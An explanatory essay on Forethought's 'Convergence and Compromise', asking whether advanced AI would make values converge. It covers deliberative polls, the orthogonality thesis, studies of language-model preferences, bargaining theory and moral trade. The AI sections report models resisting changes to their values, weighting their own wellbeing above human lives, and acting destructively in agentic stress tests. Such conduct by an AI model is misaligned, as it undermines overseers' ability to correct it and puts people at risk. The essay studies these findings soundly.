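William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Convergence and Compromise* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether most people with power would come to agree on the correct view of what makes the future good, and act on it, once AI had made society far richer and given everyone expert help with thinking.

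Suppose Ann protects a wetland because she thinks this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she cares about the wetland itself rather than about doing what is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking about people who would switch, because they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. People who all wanted this, and agreed on what was best for the world as a whole, would have a shared interest. Michael Smith's convergence thesis doesn't imply this, since his rational agents could have matching desires and still be rivals.

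MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection will make the values of people and AI systems converge. They set a high standard for convergence because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two groups could agree well enough to live in peace and still each think that the other's ideal future would waste nearly all of that value.

### Agreement that may not last

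People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for a person, wants people to be healthy. So does someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants, though neither values health for its own sake.

A hedonist and someone with different values may disagree once people have made the easy improvements and can aim directly at what they value. The hedonist's ideal life might become undifferentiated bliss, with few desires left to satisfy, and the other person might think it hardly worth living. Ann and Ben could likewise agree that the pump needs mending, but discover only once it works that she wants to flood the wetland and he wants to water the barley.

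People also have reasons to conform. Someone with unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, but pressure from outside started the change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. But if they walk 100 miles in directions only 10 degrees apart, they will end up about 17 miles from each other. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so the present closeness of their values is weak evidence about where further reflection would lead them. They might also diverge faster in future if they can alter their own natures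 or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Hikers who leave different villages for the same summit get closer as they climb. So the comparison shows only that agreement today does not guarantee agreement later, not that reflection drives people apart. Whether people would converge depends on whether there is a common set of values to reach through reflection, and on whether they would want to adopt it.

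### Learning the truth and having no truth to learn

Suppose that moral realism is correct, so some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes agreement more likely, but they expect the truth to strike most people as weird or even alien, because nothing ties it to what people already want. What happens next depends on how moral beliefs affect motivation:

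- **If people can believe that something is right without being moved to do it,** they may learn the truth and carry on as before. Many people think they ought to give more to charity and don't.
- **If moral beliefs always motivate,** people who suspect that the truth would be costly have a reason to avoid learning it, much as some people dislike being lectured about charity.

The second possibility is less of a problem for the idea that knowledge ends conflict. Someone who avoids the truth is not fully informed, so her behaviour does not show what a fully informed person would do. But it is a reason to doubt that people will become fully informed, even when they could.

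Now suppose there is no such moral truth, and what is good depends on what each person would favour after reflecting in the way they prefer. People would then have less trouble caring about the good, but there would be no single answer for their reflection to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians and want the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. The two still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of experiences is best. With no fact to settle these questions, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the two are extremely unlikely to agree.

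People also have to choose how to reflect. One person might trust her strongest intuitions, while another gives them up for a simpler theory. People may also differ over whether they are willing to become someone their present selves would not recognise. Donald Hubin considered single choices of this kind when he doubted that coherent desires must match. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people face many such choices and would have to make nearly all of them alike to reach a near-best future.

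This is a good argument against expecting near-perfect agreement, but a weaker one for expecting serious conflict, because Ann and Ben can share a well without agreeing on the most efficient way to produce pleasure. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade between people with different values could make up for some of the missing agreement. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. After working through arguments like these, he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

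### Reasons to expect more agreement

Parfit suggested that non-religious ethics is still young, and he thought we could not yet predict whether people would come to agree about it, as mathematicians do about mathematics. This is a fair warning against treating today's disagreements as permanent. But if ethics is too young for us to learn much from its disagreements, we can't learn much from its agreements either.

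Many moral disputes may also be about facts. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Other disputes rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI systems could help with both problems, and might find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, has suggested that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that even our best philosophers can barely do it.

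In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A human, an AI system and an extraterrestrial should all accept the same correct proof. If moral truths are like this, she sees a decent chance that people and AI systems will agree about them. She also describes a route to agreement that doesn't require moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to swim, and any agents who have to cooperate might similarly adopt rules such as not killing members of their own group.

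Neither route gets as far as a shared interest. As Sekatskaya says, an agent can recognise an obligation and still break it. A rule that agents adopt because they need each other may also lapse when one of them no longer needs the others. She thinks an advanced AI system might keep its moral sense even then, just as a decent person would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about babies. But the person refuses because they already care, so the example is about keeping values and gives no reason to think an agent without them would acquire them.

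People might also ignore good moral advice. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should get special weight, and would spend the money on something else. Few people would take this as a reason to spend it differently now.

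More wealth could make people more generous, since most people want only a limited amount for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but note that the world's billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn each year. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit. If two people each want to own more galaxies than the other, no amount of wealth will satisfy both.

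### When people learn and talk

Over the long run, values in different countries seem to have moved in the same direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, which shows people caring less about tradition and survival and more about self-expression as their societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. But in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the same survey to compare 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that their values had grown further apart, above all on tolerance and self-expression. Both findings can be true, because countries that move in the same direction at different speeds can end up further apart.

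Neither trend shows what learning does to values. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the major wars, because such values suit modern economies, or because countries that trade have reasons to conform. If human labour loses its economic value, liberal values may no longer suit the economy.

Experiments can separate the effect of learning from such causes. The best-known example is America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, and then survey them again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports 526 participants, all registered voters, while the organisers' slides, *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, report 523, with a control group of 844 who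 did not deliberate. The participants spent a long weekend discussing immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy.

Before a weekend spent discussing 49 proposals, Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of them. Afterwards, the two parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, significantly so on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), who ran the experiment, report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that participants' hostility towards the other party also fell sharply.

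This is good evidence that a few days of learning and discussion can bring political opponents closer, but the reason is less clear. Participants received information and got to know people they would not normally meet, and Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, credits the experience with creating empathy. The questions were also about policies, which are usually means to other ends. A Republican and a Democrat could move closer on immigration because they now agree about its effects on wages, without changing their views of what a country owes to foreigners. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that this kind of depolarisation occurs on complex policy questions rather than on symbolic issues tied to people's identities.

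The change may not have lasted either. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, reports that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run and became more involved in civic life in the long run. It also asks students to discuss why people "ultimately went back to their old views". If the participants had discovered what their values implied, we might expect them to keep the new views. But they could also have forgotten what they learned, or returned to friends and news sources that influenced them to change back.

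Simply hearing the other side seems to do less. Belot and Briscese (2022), in *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration*, offered 2,507 Americans recordings of people who disagreed with them. More than two-thirds were willing to listen, and ten percent reported changing their views as a result. Before the offer, the researchers reminded a third of the sample that nearly everyone accepts certain human rights, and another third that nearly everyone accepts certain rules of polite behaviour. These groups moved towards the centre on abortion and immigration compared with the remaining third. The reminders drew attention to values people already shared rather than giving them new ones, and a good deal of moral persuasion may work this way.

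Knowledge can also go with more disagreement. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Dan Kahan and colleagues measured how much people knew about science and how well they handled numbers. The people with the highest scores were the most divided by cultural outlook about climate change, rather than the most worried about it. Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning skills to defend what their group believes, since a mistaken opinion about the climate does an individual almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends can do a lot.

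The study measured people only once, so it does not show that teaching someone science would make them more partisan. Its participants were also not fully informed, since at least one side was wrong about the risk. But the study is evidence against the hope that every gain in knowledge brings people a little closer together. Learning more might drive people apart for a long time before they became fully informed. In America in One Room, by contrast, both sides studied the same balanced materials together, so they had less opportunity to collect arguments only for their own side.

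### Intelligence and final goals

All of this evidence comes from human beings, who share a biology and much of their upbringing. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we should not expect the same of other minds. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent system's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

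Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

His thesis is compatible with Smith's convergence thesis, because Smith's fully rational agents must do more than plan well. It could even be true if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. Bostrom gives three ways this could happen:

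- An agent's other desires could be strong enough to override the moral motive.
- A system could be extremely intelligent without forming the moral beliefs that motivate.
- A system could be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

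Bostrom does expect most intelligent agents to have reasons to stay in existence, whatever their final goals, because they can then keep working towards those goals. This similarity resembles the agreement on health and wealth and is no more reassuring, because matching intermediate goals can lead to conflict. Two systems that need the same electricity to survive may fight over it.

Most agents also have a reason to keep their final goals as they are. If Ben's only aim is a larger harvest, and he expects moral reflection to turn him into a defender of wetlands, he can predict that reflecting will lead to less barley. An intelligent agent may therefore avoid reflection as it would other threats to its plans. Bostrom notes exceptions here too, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate, or one that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

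The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people will build. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models learn to predict text that people have written, and people's values shape what they write. For example, a model that has learned how people continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is" has learned something about morality as well as English.

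Heylighen thinks intelligence can only work by limiting the options it considers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model considers only plausible continuations, and human values already influence which ones count as plausible. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

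This is a reasonable account of why language models usually give decent answers, but it does not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that other combinations are possible. A system can limit its search with rules of thumb that have nothing to do with morality. A chess program, for example, ignores most possible moves without sharing anyone's values. Even language models that give decent answers may behave badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews stress tests in which models that did well on tests of moral judgement acted destructively when they worked as autonomous agents and faced conflicting goals or social pressure.

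If language models get their values from human text, as Heylighen argues, then they began with roughly the same values as each other and as us. Any agreement among them would therefore not be convergence from different starting points.

### How similar AI models' preferences are

Researchers have measured this agreement. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their method, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ², and the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

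Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 percent of the time.

The more capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest almost never preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The more capable models also had utilities more similar to each other than the weaker models did. Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility convergence*.

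More similar values are not necessarily better ones. The preferences of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to having their values changed, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument.

Similar utilities also do not imply a shared interest. If two models both give a high utility to "You receive a pet parrot", the method counts this as agreement. But each model prefers to be the one that receives the parrot, just as Ann and Ben each want the water.

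Later studies have found that the similarity depends on what researchers measure. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and had them choose between actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. They recorded how often each model chose each of ten values. The results were almost identical across models, with correlations between 0.99 and 1 for every pair. Among 47 people who answered a sample of the same questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

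Part of the contrast probably comes from the method. Each person answered about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000, so chance affected the people's profiles much more. Two models could also have the same profile and disagree about particular cases, if one chose security in the first dilemma and benevolence in the second while the other did the reverse. The models' choices were also only weakly related to the values they reported on a standard questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

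In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices more realistic by requiring 20 models to start work on whatever they picked, and also gave the models free time.

| What the models did | How similar they were |
|---|---|
| **Chose which type of question to answer** | Very similar, with a typical correlation of about 0.79 between two models' rankings |
| **Chose which industry's job tasks to work on** | Less similar, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs near zero or slightly negative |
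| **Wrote essays on anything they liked** | Very similar in tone, with 84 percent of 400 essays labelled "contemplative" |
| **Did as they liked with web access and other tools** | Different, with two models drawing mathematical patterns and another reading astronomy news |

The models were therefore most alike in tasks that only required writing and least alike when they could act. The last row is the most relevant to conflicts of interest because future AI systems will mostly compete or cooperate through actions, but it describes short sessions in which nothing was scarce.

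A model's preferences can also vary with the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested Mazeika and colleagues' method on five models and 50 outcomes. They asked for preferences either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about two and a half times as high in one context as in another.

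Rankings of world events such as nuclear war were the most stable, while rankings of human lives, animals and the model's own survival changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when asked directly. The models therefore agree most firmly on things that nearly every human value system also supports, such as avoiding nuclear war, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect agreement to fail on finer questions.

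*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to testing reflection itself. It had six models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, in 54 runs. Three values appeared across all the models, but four models also had their own distinctive sets. For example, Claude Opus emphasised humility about its knowledge, and Grok emphasised playfulness and safety. If reflection erased differences quickly, these sets should have been harder to find. Rewriting a prompt is a very modest kind of reflection, though, and the new prompts may simply restate what developers had trained into the models.

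### Whether shared training explains the similarity

In the urn example, two people who drew different balls each had a reason to take the other's estimate seriously. If they had both looked at the same four balls, their agreement would have told them nothing new. AI models are closer to the second case, because they learn from overlapping collections of human text and developers then train many of them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

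Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models have similar utilities because of their shared training text. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity to the later training that developers use to align models with human values. Wang and colleagues could not test either explanation because they had no access to the models from before that later training. Trhlik and colleagues found some indirect support for the first explanation. Their models came from three countries and had different designs, but changing the context shifted the models' preferences between countries in the same direction, which suggests that they all learned the same associations from similar text.

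If all models learn from similar text, the more capable ones may agree more because they are better at seeing what is valuable, as someone who believes in moral truth might suggest, or because their answers contain less random error. Less error could produce the trend even if no model's underlying values changed. Suppose two models have the same underlying utilities, and the random error in each one's answers varies as much as the utilities do. The correlation between their answers will be 0.5. If better training cuts the variance of the error to a tenth of that, the correlation rises to about 0.91. Since the preferences of weaker models are less consistent, at least some of the measured convergence probably comes from reduced error.

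The models also share preferences that clearly don't reflect moral insight. Wang and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid real estate tasks, and could not find an obvious reason in the models' training. When two pupils make the same odd mistake, they may well have copied from the same source. The models' shared avoidance of real estate also suggests a common cause, which could explain why they share more admirable preferences too.

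A better test would be to train models on texts from societies with very different values and see whether the models' values grew more alike as they became more capable. The American and Chinese models in Huang and colleagues' study are only a rough substitute, because they probably learned from much of the same text. Until someone runs such a test, the similarity of AI models is good evidence that training can give many systems similar values, but it is poor evidence that intelligent agents would reach the same values from different starting points.

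Training on human text may also bring AI systems' values close to the human average without bringing them close to any particular person's. In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the 47 people, who differed widely among themselves. A model that gave the wetland the average of Ann's and Ben's weights would give the herons less water than Ann wants and more than Ben wants.

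## Bargaining between agents whose values still differ

Ann and Ben can follow a single plan without adopting an average of their values. Suppose they jointly buy a machine to run the pump. Each cares only about their own harvest, and they have to agree on a *policy*, a rule for what the machine will do in every situation it might encounter. If they choose well, an observer could think the machine served a single owner. The weak thesis, that informed agents act as if they shared a single aim although their aims differ, could be true in this way.

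### One policy for two owners

In version (c) of the quarrel, taking all the water yields 10 sacks, an even split 6 each and a fouled well 2 each. Suppose the machine can also toss coins to choose between policies. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that every policy on the Pareto frontier then maximises

*w* × (Ann's expected utility) + (1 − *w*) × (Ben's expected utility)

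for some weight *w* from 0 to 1.

In the proof, each policy is a point on a graph, with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. Because the machine can randomise between any two policies, the points form a convex shape. Through any point on the frontier, one can therefore draw a straight line that leaves the whole shape on one side. Every point on that line has the same weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights given by the line's slope, and no policy has a higher sum.

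If a sack counts as one unit of utility, the machine gives Ann all the water when *w* is above 0.6 and gives Ben all of it when *w* is below 0.4. It splits the water when *w* is between those values, and it doesn't foul the well at any value of *w*.

These weights describe the policy but don't explain why anyone chose it. As Diffractor notes in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, one can interpret any outcome on the frontier afterwards as maximizing some collective utility function, and infer each person's weight from the outcome. Although Ann and Ben share a policy, their interests still differ, because Ann still wants all the water for herself.

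If each farmer has a separate machine, both machines must use the same weights for the two farmers to get all the gains from compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves this for a model of agents who cooperate without meeting. Suppose each machine can produce either 10 sacks for its owner or 11 for the neighbour. A machine that gives its owner a weight of 0.6 and the neighbour 0.4 will choose the 10 sacks, since 0.6 × 10 is more than 0.4 × 11. If both machines do this, each farmer gets 10 sacks instead of the 11 they would each get if both machines weighed the farmers equally. Agents who compromise but still favour themselves a little therefore miss some of the gains.

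### When the owners expect different things

Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are enough when the owners have the same beliefs, and Critch and Russell worked out the case where their beliefs differ.

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain at the coast on Thursday is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.2. Each knows the other's forecast and neither wants to revise their own, so by Aumann's theorem they must have different priors. Rain at the coast affects neither field, but the machine will receive information about whether it rained there before dividing the water.

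Ann's expected utility is 0.8 times what she gets if it rains plus 0.2 times what she gets if it stays dry. Ben's is the same with the probabilities reversed. If we put both into the weighted sum and collect the terms for rain, we find that the machine should respond to rain by maximising

*w* × 0.8 × (Ann's utility) + (1 − *w*) × 0.2 × (Ben's utility).

So the machine should multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what it has observed. If the weights start out equal, rain shifts them to 4 to 1 in Ann's favour and dry weather shifts them to 4 to 1 in Ben's. Either ratio is enough for the favoured farmer to get all the water. If the same forecasts apply independently to Friday and it rains again, the ratio becomes 16 to 1. When the owners agree about the probabilities, the multipliers are equal and the ratio doesn't change.

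The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, but it changes whose welfare the machine serves. In effect, Ann and Ben have made a bet from which each expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 sacks, compared with 6 from always splitting the water. Critch and Russell's own example is a cake that Alice is 90 percent sure will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects a value of 27, and no machine with fixed weights can give both of them that much.

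But Ann and Ben cannot both be right about the rain. Their bet always produces 10 sacks in total, while splitting the water produces 12. If the true chance of rain is one half, each will average 5 sacks, which is less than they would get by splitting. If they had compared evidence and agreed on one forecast, they would have had no reason to make this bet. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists such exchanges of information as an unsolved part of the problem. For example, Ann might accept a lower weight in return for learning what Ben knows.

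Once it has rained, the policy gives Ben nothing, so he would do better to stop the machine. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if both parties are still willing to honour them after one has lost the bet. The farmers who agreed, before the hail forecast, to pool their harvests would also have been tempted to break their agreement.

### Whether negotiation can define what is right

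Critch also offers a moral interpretation of the shifting weights. The machine behaves like a single agent with two hypotheses, one that Ann is right about the world and her utility is the correct one to maximise, and the other that the same is true of Ben. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction, but suggests that if a person reasoned this way, the shift towards one set of values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

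Some people go further and define what is right as the result of negotiating for long enough. The argument has four steps:

1. If Ann and Ben disagree about a probability, a bookmaker can profit from them for certain. Ann will pay 7 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, and Ben will pay 7 for one that pays 10 if it doesn't. The bookmaker collects 14 and pays out 10, so Ann and Ben would do better to bet with each other.
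2. Differences in what they want also create opportunities for deals that benefit both.
3. Once they have made every such bet and deal, they act like one agent with one prior and one utility function.
4. "What is right" is whatever that agent would do, much as some American pragmatists defined truth as what scientists would eventually agree on.

If this is correct, informed agents could agree about what is right even if their desires never match. But negotiation can end at any point on the Pareto frontier, which, as Critch points out, includes a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other. Once Ann has all the water, no deal can help Ben without hurting her. The result therefore depends on where the parties start and on what each can do if the talks fail.

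John Nash proposed a way to predict which agreement two parties will reach. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one. If Ann and Ben would otherwise foul the well and harvest 2 sacks each, the solution is an even split, which gives each a gain of 4 sacks.

Suppose Ben buys a pump so powerful that if the talks fail, he will harvest 6 sacks and Ann none. An even split no longer gains him anything. The Nash solution is now to toss a coin to decide whether to split the water evenly or let Ben take it all, so Ann expects 3 sacks and Ben expects 8. The machine's weights for this policy are 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. Neither farmer has learned anything about the crops, the herons or who needs the water more, so if the result of negotiation defined what is right, Ben would have changed what is right just by buying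 a pump.

In a passage that Otsuka (2025) quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls denied that the principle "to persons according to their threat advantage" could be the basis of political justice, and held that a fair agreement must remove bargaining advantages that people have inherited from the past. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on rational bargaining without a veil of ignorance. According to the blog Hands and Cities, his bargainers know who they are and what social advantages they have, and may be completely indifferent to one another.

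Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) gives a workplace example of such a morality. A boss has a meeting that tends to run late just before one with an employee. The employee regularly waits, because the boss finds it unacceptable to wait on the one day a week when the earlier meeting ends on time. If both value an hour equally, the arrangement treats the boss's utility as worth at least seven times the employee's. The essay describes this kind of morality as repugnant because it requires the least of the rich and the most of the poor. Those who cannot bargain at all, such as the herons, do even worse. They have nothing to offer and no way to threaten anyone, so they count only as far as Ann cares about them.

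A defender could reply that ordinary morality already works this way. In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman tested whether people's moral judgements take account of each party's alternatives and how much each has at stake. Young (2025) reports in *We let those with more power keep it* that the study's participants, more than 3,000 people in the United States, tended to find it acceptable for the stronger party to get a better deal. This is some evidence that people's moral judgements reflect bargaining power, but it does not show that they should. The researchers call this tendency a bias that could help perpetuate inequality.

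### Cooperating without an agreement

Bargainers need to communicate, and they usually need some way to enforce what they agree. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and reasoning, argued in 1983 that sufficiently similar agents can sometimes cooperate without either. He called this *superrationality*, using "super" to mean including everyone, not exceptionally rational.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to you:

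| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player thinks as you do, and will make the same choice as you with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. If you cooperate, your expected payoff is 3*p*. If you defect, it is *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). If *p* is 0.9, you can expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

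Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. The children don't choose the answer, and each can expect the others to get the same one if they all calculate correctly. Likewise, if reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it should lead players who reason similarly to cooperate too.

Whether you should accept this argument depends on your decision theory:

- **Causal decision theory** judges an act by what it causes. Your choice doesn't affect the other player's, and defecting gives you 2 more if they cooperate and 1 more if they defect. You should therefore defect, even against an exact copy of yourself.
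- **Evidential decision theory** judges an act by what you should expect if you perform it, so it recommends cooperating when *p* is above 5/7.
- **Functional decision theory** treats your choice as the output of a procedure that similar agents also run, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. Some variants of causal decision theory agree.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld favours cooperation but cites a survey in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20 percent took the opposite side. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take the causal side. Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes commit in advance to cooperating. For example, if you know that someone will copy you tonight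 and make you play against the copies tomorrow, you can cause all of them to cooperate by committing now.

Superrational players each want the highest payoff for themselves, so they do not share an interest. They cooperate because each treats their own choice as evidence about the others' choices, and information can remove that reason. Oesterheld imagines a game in which 20 players submit their choices by post. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to their own. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. Before you post your card, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the players tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you do better by defecting. The same would be true if you had heard that all the others would cooperate. When every player hears such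 a prediction, nearly all defect.

Fully informed agents would know one another's choices, so they could cooperate this way only by sticking to the policy they would have chosen before they found out. Oesterheld thinks rational agents should do this, and decision theorists call agents who do so *updateless*. But Hofstadter's reason for cooperating does not apply to agents who decide based on everything they know.

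### Agents too far away to meet

Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth are often similar enough, or ignorant enough of each other's choices, for superrationality to matter much. He instead applies it to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but whom we can never contact.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where you live. You can either reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to you, or build a flourishing society that is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who also value art and science. Far away, a lover of art may live in a world full of art but also of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your decision to help her values is evidence that she will help yours. Treutlein calls cooperation on this basis *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

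The correlation between your decision and any one agent's may be tiny. But if your cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more of them to do so. The agents who help you don't have to be the ones you help. You may be able to help some who can't help you, while others help you even though you can't help them.

Agents with different values will find it hard to settle on common weights for their utilities if they can't discuss them. They could rescale everybody's utilities by a standard formula and add them up, but Treutlein objects that this could leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution might be a natural choice for agents who have to guess what others will choose. However, that solution depends on what each agent would get without an agreement, and it is unclear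 what this means when nobody negotiates. Some groups of agents may also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

The proposal also requires the universe to be large enough, causal decision theory to be wrong, and the distant agents to care about what happens here and to have values we can guess. If any of these conditions fails, we would give up something for strangers and have no reason to expect anything back.

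### Trading between moral views

People who can communicate may be able to trade over moral aims as well as water. EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. Each also thinks it would be good to do something for the other's cause. If Greg gives to an anti-poverty charity and Paul becomes a vegetarian in return, both may think the world has improved, although they still disagree about what matters most.

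Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse think trades between groups with different values give more reason for optimism about the long-term future than convergence does. They imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant world by common-sense standards, while a minority wants the largest possible total of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each group would then get a future close to the best it can imagine.

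This division works because one galaxy is enough to satisfy the majority almost completely. It would fail if both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible. They might still gain from a *hybrid good*, which satisfies two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Once Ann and Ben learned that the wetland fed the well, it was a hybrid good for them, since it supported her herons and his barley.

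Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers two groups that each control half the resources and always want more of what they value. Even a perfect hybrid good can only double what each group gets, because it lets each benefit from all the resources instead of half. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred groups. Similar views may be especially hard to combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

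Larger gains are possible if everyone cares a little about the same thing. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If everyone chooses civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies that are each a thousandth as valuable to them, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards than if everyone had chosen copies.

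So agents can act almost as if they shared an interest even when they mostly want different things. But the agreement is fragile, because each of the million would do better still by keeping their own galaxy for copies while everyone else contributed to the civilisations. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, but Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even when the parties have very advanced technology.

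### Threats

Knowing what other people value also makes it possible to threaten them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. In an ordinary trade, Bob could decline and be no worse off, but here he may think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether he complies or refuses.

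A few threats could do great damage if people carry them out. Suppose people carrying out threats spend 1 percent of all resources on making things as bad as possible, and everyone else spends the other 99 percent on making things as good as possible. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future has 98 percent of its potential value. If they count a hundred times as much, it has 99 − 100 = −1 percent, which is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people willing to make threats may take most of the resources from those who are not.

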